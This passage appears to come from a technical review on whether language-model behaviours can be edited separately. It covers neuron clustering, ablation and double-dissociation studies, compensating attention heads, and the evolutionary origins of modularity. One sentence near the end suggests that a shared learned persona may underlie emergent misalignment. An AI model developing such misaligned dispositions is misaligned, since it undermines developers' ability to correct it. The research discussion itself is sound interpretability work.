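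Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons by joint activity in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the neurons' activity on thousands of prompts from seven categories, such as coding, mathematics and translation. Their algorithm sorts neurons and prompts into K modules at the same time, without seeing the categories. It looks for the division that maximizes

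L = ξ × K / Σ_k [1 / (|U_k| |S_k|)]

U_k and S_k are the sets of neurons and prompts in module k, and |U_k| and |S_k| are the sizes of those sets. The quantity ξ is the average activity of neurons on prompts in their own module, after putting all neurons on the same scale. The rest of the formula is an average of module sizes that penalizes very small modules.

The modules matched recognizable subjects. In the 3-billion-parameter model, dividing the neurons into ten modules produced one for algorithmic programming. With 20 modules, separate ones appeared for debugging and for software and systems programming. In the largest model, a simple classifier using only the average activity of 15 modules identified a new prompt's category 82% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. With modules from k-means, a standard clustering method, it reached 79%, so much of this information does not depend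 on the new algorithm. Random groups of neurons might also carry some of it, but Yu and colleagues did not report testing them.

These results show that different subjects activate different mixtures of neurons. The paper's title suggests that the modules are also decoupled, but the results don't show this. The algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so it would produce separate modules even if most neurons served several purposes. Earlier work that Yu and colleagues cite found considerable overlap between the sets of neurons used for different functions. The study did not rerun the algorithm after shuffling each neuron's activity across prompts, which would be a useful null model. It also did not change one module and measure performance on all seven categories, which would be a direct test of decoupling.

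### Do clusters make edits safer?

Clusters are not a reliable guide to safe edits, because some tightly clustered networks have behaviors that can't be separated and some unclustered networks have behaviors that can.

A network's connections can form clusters even when its behaviors are hard to change separately. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma, a language model, on chemistry questions while penalizing connections between four clusters. They then ran the model with one cluster switched off, and with only one switched on. Hardly any cluster specialized in one category of question, so editing a cluster to change answers in one category would probably affect other categories too. This may be because a single answer needs several clusters. Fine-tuned GPT-2 models with the same kind of clustering failed on 80% of samples when only one cluster in a layer was switched on.

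Separable behaviors can also exist without clustered wiring. Golechha and colleagues found that in CIFAR-10 image classifiers trained without any pressure to form clusters, groups of units still specialized in different labels, much as they did in the clustered versions. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on all the CIFAR-10 classes except one, and accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but only slightly on the rest. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. Csordás and colleagues did not measure how clustered their networks were, so Golechha and colleagues' result is clearer evidence. Both studies removed units or weights, which is a cruder change than most edits.

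A very small network shows why wiring can be so misleading. Suppose two hidden units pass two inputs, x_1 and x_2, to two outputs, y_1 and y_2, without thresholds. In one version, each hidden unit copies one input to one output. The wiring consists of two separate chains, and Q is 0.5. In another version, the hidden units are

h_1 = (x_1 + x_2)/√2

h_2 = (x_1 − x_2)/√2

and the outputs are

y_1 = (h_1 + h_2)/√2

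y_2 = (h_1 − h_2)/√2

Substituting the hidden units into the outputs gives y_1 = x_1 and y_2 = x_2, so the two versions behave identically. But in the second version, each hidden unit connects equally strongly to every input and output. McDiarmid and Skerman note that the highest possible Q for graphs of this type is 0.

Switching off either hidden unit would change both outputs, but an editor can still double y_1 without changing y_2 by doubling the two weights that lead into y_1. Q depends on how the network divides its computation among individual units, but an edit can coordinate changes to several weights so that other behaviors stay the same.

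## Ablation: which abilities fail together

Ablation gives more direct evidence about function than connection-based measures do. If removing one group of neurons ruins arithmetic but leaves grammar intact, there is some reason to hope that the two can be edited separately. Neuroscientists reason similarly about patients with brain injuries.

### Double dissociation

Suppose that after a stroke, a patient makes grammatical errors but can still do arithmetic. Language and arithmetic may use different parts of the brain, or they may share a part that language needs more of, so that a moderate injury affects only language. Another patient who has lost arithmetic but not language would rule out the second explanation, because if both abilities depended on the same part, whichever patient had lost more of it would be worse at both. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

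For a network, let D(S, t) be the drop in accuracy on task t after ablating a set of units S. If S_a contains the units that seem most important for task a, and S_b those for task b, a double dissociation requires

D(S_a, a) > D(S_b, a) and D(S_b, b) > D(S_a, b)

Removing a task's own units must hurt performance on that task more than removing the other task's units does. This can hold for both tasks even when the two sets of units overlap a good deal, so the size of the difference matters too.

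The result of an ablation depends on how researchers pick the units to remove, because a neuron that is active during a task may not be necessary for it. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) switched off neurons in LLaMA2-7B that an earlier method had identified as active mainly on English, Chinese or Vietnamese text. Scores on a test in the matching language fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Researchers also have to decide whether to replace the units' activity with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on another input. Zero and the average remove information, while a value from another input can supply false information.

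Removing enough units from any network damages all of its abilities, so researchers need a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen units, preferably from the same layers.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The largest test of this kind on language models is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026). They used 46 tasks from four domains that seem to depend on different networks in the human brain:

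- language, such as making verbs agree with their subjects
- formal reasoning, such as arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short program prints
- physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats
- social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition

The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters. None has separate expert subsets built in, so any division of labor arose during training.

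Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly and have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues gave each feed-forward neuron i a score:

score_i = (z_i − z′_i) × ∂L/∂z_i

Here z_i and z′_i are the neuron's activations on the original and altered problems, and L measures how strongly the model prefers the original problem's answer to the altered one's. A neuron scores high if it responds to the difference between the problems and influences the answer. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

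The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains shared far more neurons than expected by chance.

To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers took one task's top neurons and, while the model did another task, replaced their activations with those from the altered version of the problem it was solving. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model got both versions right. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Both ablations replaced the same number of neurons, so each is a control for the other.

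The table gives the results by domain, averaged over the six models. Overlaps are percentages and drops are percentage points.

| Domain (number of tasks) | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on the domain's other tasks | Drop on tasks in other domains | Drop when other domains' neurons are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal (20) | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
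| Language (8) | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical (9) | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social (9) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. Replacing either domain's neurons harmed that domain much more than replacing neurons from other domains did. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker, because its drop of 7.9 points was not significantly larger than the cross-domain drops.

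The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to about 19 points, still far above the 2.5-point average for pairs from different domains. The difference was significant in each of the six models.

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could account for some of the overlap. Han and colleagues used an algorithm to group the tasks by shared neurons, and the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping the tasks by text similarity scored 0.39 at best. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains after the researchers accounted for similar text. But this difference was much smaller when they used the best measure of sentence meaning instead of cruder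 ones, so similar content probably explains part of the pattern.

GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, got both versions right for 77% of the language pairs but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio was only 1.6. Han and colleagues conclude that the modular pattern appears only when a model can do the tasks. That is plausible, but GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training, so results from this one weak model can't show whether ability, size or training explains its weaker pattern.

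### What the result means for editing

The four domains are broad abilities, but many of the behaviors developers want to edit, such as honesty, concision or willingness to refuse, affect answers on every subject. A model can be dishonest about both physics and people, so separate neurons for physical and social reasoning don't imply that honesty is separate from, say, politeness.

The scoring method also tends to miss neurons that the domains share. A neuron whose activation is the same on both versions of a problem scores zero because swapping the activations changes nothing, even if the model could not process the problem without that neuron. The researchers also scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, by which time the model has done much of its processing of the problem. So the experiment shows that different neurons determine the answers in different domains, but not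 that the domains use separate neurons throughout.

The separation also fades as more neurons are included. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. Across all six models, the top 5% sets overlapped by 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so these larger sets may be a better guide to its side effects.

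Removal also differs from adjustment. In a comparison of replacement values in Qwen2.5-32B, most of the drop in accuracy came from false information. Each entry gives the drop within the domain, with the drop on other domains' tasks in parentheses.

| Domain | Value from the altered problem | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
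| Physical | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

Replacing the neurons' activity with average values lowered the model's score by only 2 to 8 points in each domain, so the model can do most of these tasks without the information in those neurons. Editing them seems to be a good way to redirect an answer but not to delete an ability. None of the three replacements tests whether moderately increasing the neurons' activity would improve one ability without affecting the others.

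### A few neurons that every ability needs

Some neurons matter to everything a model does. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal cripples a model. They added noise to a 30-token text and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set neurons to zero one after another, starting with those that changed most, until the model's perplexity rose at least tenfold. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

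In the 21 models tested, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. Zeroing three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from 10 to about 22,000. Its scores fell to zero on all seven benchmarks, which included math, coding and factual questions. The scores of two models with 70 billion parameters also fell to zero. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons, or the 1,000 most active ones, had only a modest effect on the same models.

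Qin and colleagues then removed every possible combination of the four critical neurons in each of two small models.

| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered much.

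Weights show a similar pattern. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for weights important for English, Chinese and French alike. Zeroing the top 1% of them raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to 3.8 million. Zeroing weights that mattered mainly for one language did much less general damage.

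Cui and colleagues also used six models' activations to predict brain scans of people listening to *The Little Prince*. Removing the shared weights reduced prediction accuracy by 60%, more than removing random weights did. Removing English or French weights affected predictions for both English and French listeners more than for Chinese listeners. The researchers note that the 60% drop may partly reflect general damage to the models.

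These results don't conflict with the 46-task study, whose method would miss neurons that work the same way on every problem. They also don't show that abilities can't change separately. When the main fuse blows, every light in a house goes out, even though each has its own switch. An editor should avoid the critical neurons but can still look for parts of the network that the abilities don't share.

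### Neurons for particular languages

Le and Li looked for language-specific neurons by estimating how much each neuron contributed to the model's output, instead of how active it was. They then set these neurons to zero in LLaMA2-7B. As controls, they removed the same number of random neurons from the same parts of the network. Each language had a different multiple-choice test, with scores given as percentages.

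| Neurons removed | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random, matched to English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Random, matched to Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Random, matched to Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

Le and Li describe the neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it. The Vietnamese neurons fit this description, since removing them lowered the Vietnamese score by 15 points, the English score by 11 and the Chinese score by 7. But the description doesn't fit the Chinese neurons, because removing them lowered the Chinese score by only 1.6 points, less than removing random neurons did, and lowered the Vietnamese and English scores more.

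The English neurons look selective only because the model's English score started further above chance, which is about 25% on each test. Removing them eliminated 53% of the model's advantage over chance in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese. English and Vietnamese barely meet the definition of a double dissociation, because removing the Vietnamese neurons hurt English almost as much as removing the English neurons did.

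The separation was clearer in the chat version of the model, where removing the same Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 12 points and the other two scores by only 2 to 3. But removing the English neurons still lowered the Vietnamese score more than the English score.

### Neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness

Helpfulness and harmlessness are closer to the dispositions developers want to edit than arithmetic or grammar are. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied both in reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train a chatbot to prefer the better ones. They trained 54 small reward models, some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both. In each, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data.

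The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. The researchers then set groups of neurons to zero in the models trained for both goals.

| Neurons removed | Change on harmlessness tasks (points) | Change on helpfulness tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Only in the harmlessness set | −1.2 | −0.8 |
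| Only in the helpfulness set | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons seem to matter most, but the comparison is uneven. If two sets of equal size share half of their combined neurons, the shared group is twice as large as each unshared group. It may also contain more of the most active neurons, so setting it to zero disturbs the network more. The table includes no random group of the same size for comparison.

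Removing helpfulness neurons from models trained only to be helpful lowered their scores on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised their scores on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence that the neurons suppress harmlessness. But general damage could also raise harmlessness scores by making the models' choices more random. The models preferred a refusal to a dangerous answer only 0.2% of the time before the ablation and 14% of the time afterward, while choosing at random would give 50%.

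A better test of conflict was to copy activations into the models trained for both goals, once from a helpful model and once from a harmless one, and record whether the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for random ones, so the two goals seem to need different activity from the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks, both averages were close to zero (−0.04 and +0.09).

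An edit that raises or lowers all of these neurons together would probably help one goal and hurt the other. But two behaviors can use the same units and still respond separately to a well-chosen combination of changes, as in hidden pleiotropy.

### Two senses of one word

At a much finer grain, a model has to distinguish the two meanings of a word such as "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) looked for neurons that do this in GPT-2. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

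|μ_A − μ_B| / σ

where μ_A and μ_B are its average activations on sentences with each meaning and σ is its typical variation within a meaning. They counted a neuron as selective if this was above 2, which was true of fewer than 1% of neurons.

For each of 53 words, researchers replaced the activations of 142 neurons at a time with average values and measured the change in perplexity on sentences using each meaning of the word.

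| Neurons replaced | First meaning | Second meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for the first meaning | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for the second meaning | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Active for both meanings | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

This has the form of a double dissociation, but the evidence is strong only for the second meaning. For the first, replacing random neurons changed perplexity by 0.64, more than the 0.55 from replacing that meaning's own neurons. In a separate test with clearer results, the model favored words that fit the right meaning 73% of the time. That rate fell by 8 points without the selective neurons and by less than 1 point without the neurons active for both meanings.

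Ait Hou and Hwa also used ROME, which rewrites a fact in one layer, to change the model's prediction for one meaning of a word. Restricting the edit to the selective neurons raised their measure of how well it preserved the other meaning from 0.519 to 0.540, a small but statistically significant gain.

### When later layers compensate

Ablation can make important units look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found this self-repair in several families of models. It was usually incomplete, but it varied from prompt to prompt and sometimes overcorrected.

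*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads contribute heavily to this prediction. The model's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong one by 2.57 on average, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group alone.

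An editor who tested each group alone might decide that both are safe to change. Disabling the first group would appear to have almost no side effects, but a later edit to the second group could leave the model unable to name the right person.

Gong and colleagues find backups by removing the main heads first and then testing every other head u:

score(u) = (effect of removing u when the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing u when they are present)

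Geneticists use double knockouts for the same purpose. The score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers first removed three different heads, whose loss caused similar overall damage, the score ranked the backup higher 40% of the time. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

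*Every Ablation Is a Dose* by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gives a different explanation, in which the compensating units aren't dormant backups but have been pushing against the main signal all along. When the signal disappears, so does their opposition to it. The researchers tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. They varied the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how much each later unit r contributed to the answer:

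E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The dose λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no difference between true and false, and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. The term own_r is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal. A unit with negative γ_r is a counterweight, meaning that it helps the right answer more as the signal weakens.

A counterweight should respond in proportion to the fall in the signal, while a dormant backup should do nothing until the signal falls far enough. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at doses in between. In the GPT-2 naming task, seven of the ten heads the method could test also followed the rule, all as counterweights, and the other three may work differently.

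The difference between counterweights and dormant backups matters for small edits. Suppose a component adds 10 points to a behavior and counterweights subtract 4 in response. Removing the component lowers the behavior by only 6 points, and halving its signal lowers it by 3. Ablation therefore predicts the effect of the smaller edit quite well, though it understates the component's direct contribution. Dormant backups might not respond to a small edit, which could then have a larger effect than ablation would suggest.

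### Activations outside their normal range

Ablation can also make separate abilities look connected, because an abnormal activation may disrupt later layers that don't normally depend on the unit. Ahmad and colleagues show how this can happen by working out the dose that a replacement value v corresponds to:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the true and false versions of a statement, and Δ is its activation on the opposite version minus its activation on the present one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for true statements and 6 for false ones. For a true statement, m is 5 and Δ is 2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 5, which makes the signal five times as strong as normal instead of removing it. For a false statement, the dose is −5, which reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong. Setting the neuron to 5 would give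 a dose of 0 in both cases and remove only the difference between true and false.

Abnormal activations may explain part of the collapse that Qin and colleagues found. Llama 3 models choose among about 128,000 tokens, so a model that had lost all its knowledge and gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. With four neurons set to zero, Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of 1.6 million, so it was confidently wrong, which lost information alone doesn't explain. Those neurons may normally prevent overconfident predictions, or zero may be so unusual a value for them that it disrupts every later layer.

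Qin and colleagues got the same results with more precise arithmetic, which rules out rounding errors but not abnormal activations. A better test for abnormal activations would be to repeat the ablation with each ablated neuron set to its average value. If the models then kept working, the original collapse would be weak evidence about whether the abilities share a function. In Qwen2.5-72B, perplexity stayed below the number of tokens in the vocabulary, which is the perplexity of uniform guessing, so lost information alone could explain that result.

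## Why organisms evolve modules and whether gradient descent would

Biologists have several explanations for why organisms have parts that can change separately. Each depends on a condition, such as a changing environment or connections that use up resources. If ordinary training lacks these conditions, we have less reason to expect it to produce behaviors that can be edited separately, and developers may have to add the conditions themselves.

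### The cost of complexity

One reason to expect modules comes from Fisher's geometric model, in which a mutation moves an organism in a random direction through a space of traits. Fitness falls with distance from a single optimum in that space. Let n be the number of traits, z the organism's distance from the optimum, and r the distance that the mutation moves it.

If m is the part of the move that points toward the optimum, the new squared distance is

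z² − 2zm + r²

so the mutation helps only if m is greater than r²/2z. The rest of the move is sideways, which takes the organism farther from the optimum. For a random direction in many dimensions, m roughly follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation r/√n. The chance that the mutation helps is therefore

P = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table gives results for mutations a tenth as large as the distance to the optimum (r/z = 0.1).

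| Number of traits | Chance that a mutation helps | Typical size of m, as a share of r |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 400 | 0.16 | 5% |
| 2,500 | 0.006 | 2% |

The geneticist Allen Orr used this model to calculate how fast a population adapts, and found that the rate falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traits (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012, *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*). With more traits, mutations are less likely to help, less likely to spread if they do help, and less beneficial if they spread. Biologists call this the cost of complexity.

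Welch and Waxman found that modular pleiotropy does not remove the disadvantage of complexity. A mutation that affects only 25 traits can still be less likely to help than one in a 25-trait organism, because each module is closer to its optimum than the whole organism is. Suppose an organism has 2,500 traits in 100 modules of 25, all equally far from their optima. Squared distances add up, so if the organism is a distance z from its optimum, each module is z/10 from its own. A mutation of size r = z/10 is then as large as the module's whole distance from its optimum, and its chance of helping is 1 − Φ(1 × 5/2), or about 0.006, the same as without modules.

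Modules speed up adaptation when only one trait needs to change, as is usually the case in editing, but they are an advantage only under some conditions.

### Why a gradient step avoids this cost

Unlike a random mutation, a gradient step in Fisher's model goes straight toward the optimum if the loss is z²/2, where z is the distance to the optimum. A step of length r reduces that distance to z − r, so a step with r/z = 0.1 brings the network 10% closer whether there are 25 traits or 25 billion.

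Real training is less efficient, partly because the loss is steeper in some directions than in others. Developers also estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples, which adds noise. If the noise has variance σ² in each of n weights, and the loss is z²/2, the expected change in loss for a step size η is

−η|g|² + ½η²(|g|² + nσ²)

where g is the true gradient. The number of weights therefore matters again. If the total noise nσ² is nine times |g|², the largest step that helps on average is a tenth of what it would be without noise. But a developer can reduce the noise by using larger batches, without making the network more modular.

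In Kim and colleagues' model with universal pleiotropy, an evolving population follows the fitness gradient, and each trait's distance from its optimum shrinks exponentially. If selection on one trait is four times as strong as on another, the first trait's distance falls to a sixteenth of its starting value in the time the other's takes to halve. With a separate chromosome for each trait, the population instead settles into a balance that keeps the ratio of the two distances constant.

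In this model, plain gradient descent follows the same path whether each weight controls one trait or an equal mixture of both, as long as the two mixtures are perpendicular. So although modular organization can change the course of evolution, it doesn't speed up gradient descent here, and there is no speed advantage to favor it.

### Demanding tasks

A difficult task may favor some separation even without any other pressure. In *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon (2011) evolved networks of 4 to 19 nodes to reproduce curves with different numbers of bends. They treated the output at each of 100 points along the curve as a trait. To measure a weight's pleiotropy, they mutated the weight many times and applied the participation-ratio formula to the average effects on the 100 outputs. A weight that affected three outputs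 equally and no others would score 3.

Pleiotropy fell as the networks adapted, and it was generally lower in networks that had to match more complicated curves. In one set of runs, only networks with an average pleiotropy below 45 exceeded 40% of the maximum fitness. The researchers concluded that a network needs mutations with restricted effects to fine-tune its output.

In the same study, 1,296 of 1,368 networks had more modular links between weights and outputs than random links would give. This is weaker evidence of useful modules than it looks, because even a network without them could beat random links. Neighboring points on a smooth curve have similar inputs, so a mutation that changes one output tends to change the next one too, a pattern that random links lack.

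Training a language model is demanding, so this cause is present, but the experiment does not show how much separation it produces in a large network trained by gradient descent. Complexity also had a disadvantage in the experiment. When Le Nagard and colleagues moved networks from a difficult curve to a simpler one, the number of independent ways mutations could change the output gradually fell.

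### Goals that change one part at a time

The leading explanation for biological modules is that organisms face modularly varying goals, which change but keep the same subproblems. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested this by evolving logic circuits and small neural networks on a computer. Under a fixed goal, the systems did not become modular, and those that started out modular soon stopped being so.

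Kashtan and Alon then changed the goal every 20 generations. For example, a circuit might have to report whether x differs from y and z differs from w, and 20 generations later, whether at least one of those pairs differs. Modular circuits evolved, and *Evolution of Modularity* reports that they reached a given level of performance much faster than circuits evolved under a fixed goal. Changing the goals at random did not produce modules.

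Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reduced the idea to a model simple enough to solve exactly. An organism is a matrix A that turns inputs V into outputs, and U contains the correct outputs. Its fitness is

F = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²

F₀ is a constant, ‖A‖² is the sum of the matrix's squared entries, ε is the penalty on large entries, and the last term measures errors.

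A small example shows how varying goals can favor modules. Suppose goal 1 is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1), and goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). A mixed matrix with ½ in all four positions meets goal 1, and its squared entries add up to 1. A modular matrix that copies each input to its own output also meets goal 1, but its squared entries add up to 2, so selection for goal 1 alone favors the mixed matrix. Under goal 2, the best mixed matrix has −½ in two positions. If the goals alternate, a population with mixed matrices must change the signs of two entries at every switch, while the modular matrix meets both goals without changing.

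Some evidence from nature supports this explanation. Bacteria whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks. *Evolution of Modularity* gives the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, as the opposite case, since its job hardly ever changes and most of its pieces have no obvious separate function.

However, the effect depends on conditions. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that it appears only at certain rates of change and can be absent in other types of network. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that alternating targets did not increase modularity in a model of hosts and parasites, even when only half of the relevant genes had to change.

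A language model's training data also varies. One batch may contain recipes and the next computer code. But these tasks do not conflict the way "and" conflicts with "or". The text usually indicates which task applies, so one set of weights can do them all without being rebuilt when the task changes. Random batches also switch between tasks far too quickly for the network to adapt fully to any one of them.

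Mixed data can still rule out some non-modular solutions. In the matrix example, training on both goals together would produce the modular matrix, because no other matrix meets both. But in a network with hidden layers, the data constrains only the relation between inputs and outputs, and many internal arrangements can produce the same relation.

### Several patterns from one genome

Ordinary training may be closer to specialization, in which one genome has to produce different patterns of gene activity under different conditions, such as in different organs. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules arise because they allow new patterns to evolve without disrupting old ones. Unlike modularly varying goals, specialization does not require the environment to keep changing.

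In simulations described in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, populations selected for one pattern had an average normalized modularity score of −0.16. After selection for a second pattern as well, the average was 2.46. A language model also has to do different things in different contexts, such as writing code or comforting someone, with the same weights. This may help explain why broad domains such as grammar and arithmetic rely on partly different neurons. It gives less reason to expect modules for tendencies such as honesty, which apply in nearly every context.

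Selection can also link traits. Suppose that fitness falls by (x₁ − x₂)², the squared difference between two traits. A mutation that raises both traits by one unit leaves fitness unchanged, but one that raises only the first lowers fitness by one unit if the traits were equal before. Selection will therefore tend to keep genetic arrangements in which the two traits change together.

Yeast may provide an example. *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast* reports that, in populations evolved with little glucose, 85% of the single mutations that first helped improved growth during both fermentation and respiration, which biologists had considered physiologically distinct. This is surprising because the cost of complexity implies that mutations with large effects on several traits should rarely help. Couce (2024), in *Regulatory networks may evolve to favor adaptive foresight*,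 suggests that gene regulation may have evolved so that one mutation is useful in several environments that tend to occur together. In the second step of the experiment, adaptation became more modular.

Training data contains many such combinations. A careless author may make errors in both reasoning and sourcing, so a network could reduce its loss by learning one feature that predicts both. The resulting module might help the network predict text but make it harder to edit only one of the behaviors. The shared persona that may contribute to emergent misalignment could have formed this way.

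### Costly connections

Modules could also be a by-product of keeping connections few and short. In the brain, long connections use material and energy, and signals take longer to travel along them. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested whether pressure to limit connections is enough to produce modules when the goal never changes.

The researchers evolved small networks with an artificial retina of eight pixels. Each network had to report whether a certain kind of pattern appeared on both the left and right sides. In one group, selection favored performance alone. In the other, it also favored a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, though this second criterion applied only 25% of the time. Each group had 50 runs of 25,000 generations. The researchers also changed the task from "both sides" to "either side", or the reverse, and measured how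 long perfectly performing networks took to adapt.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which modules separated the left and right inputs | 0% | 56% |
| Median performance | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Part of the increase in Q probably comes from sparsity, which raises Q even in random networks. The connection cost also raised Q on a task that needed information from all eight pixels and had no natural parts. The left–right separation is better evidence of useful modules. The faster adaptation is also consistent with useful modules, but the networks evolved under a connection cost were smaller too, so they had fewer weights to adjust.

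Clune and colleagues got similar results when they penalized the number of connections instead of their length. A random second objective did not have this effect, so selecting for two objectives does not by itself explain the results.

The nearest equivalent in ordinary training is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That is quite different from a penalty per connection, as the earlier example of two networks with identical behavior shows. In one network, each of the two hidden units connects one input to one output, while in the other, each hidden unit connects to both inputs and both outputs.

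| Cost | Separate wiring | Tangled wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 4 | 8 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 5.7 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |

A penalty on the number of connections favors the separate wiring, but weight decay penalizes both wirings equally. Real networks apply thresholds to individual units, so the penalties may not be exactly equal there. Still, replacing one large weight with several small ones reduces a squared penalty, and weight decay shrinks a weight more slowly as it approaches zero. The exactly solvable model also suggests that weight decay does not favor modules, since its penalty term has that form and constant goals still produced non-modular matrices, according to Lorenz and colleagues.

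Sparse wiring can also arise from the way mutations work. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that add a random number to the strength of an interaction with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. Multiplication keeps weak interactions weak, so many end up near zero. When the goals were modular, multiplicative mutations produced modules, while additive mutations did not.

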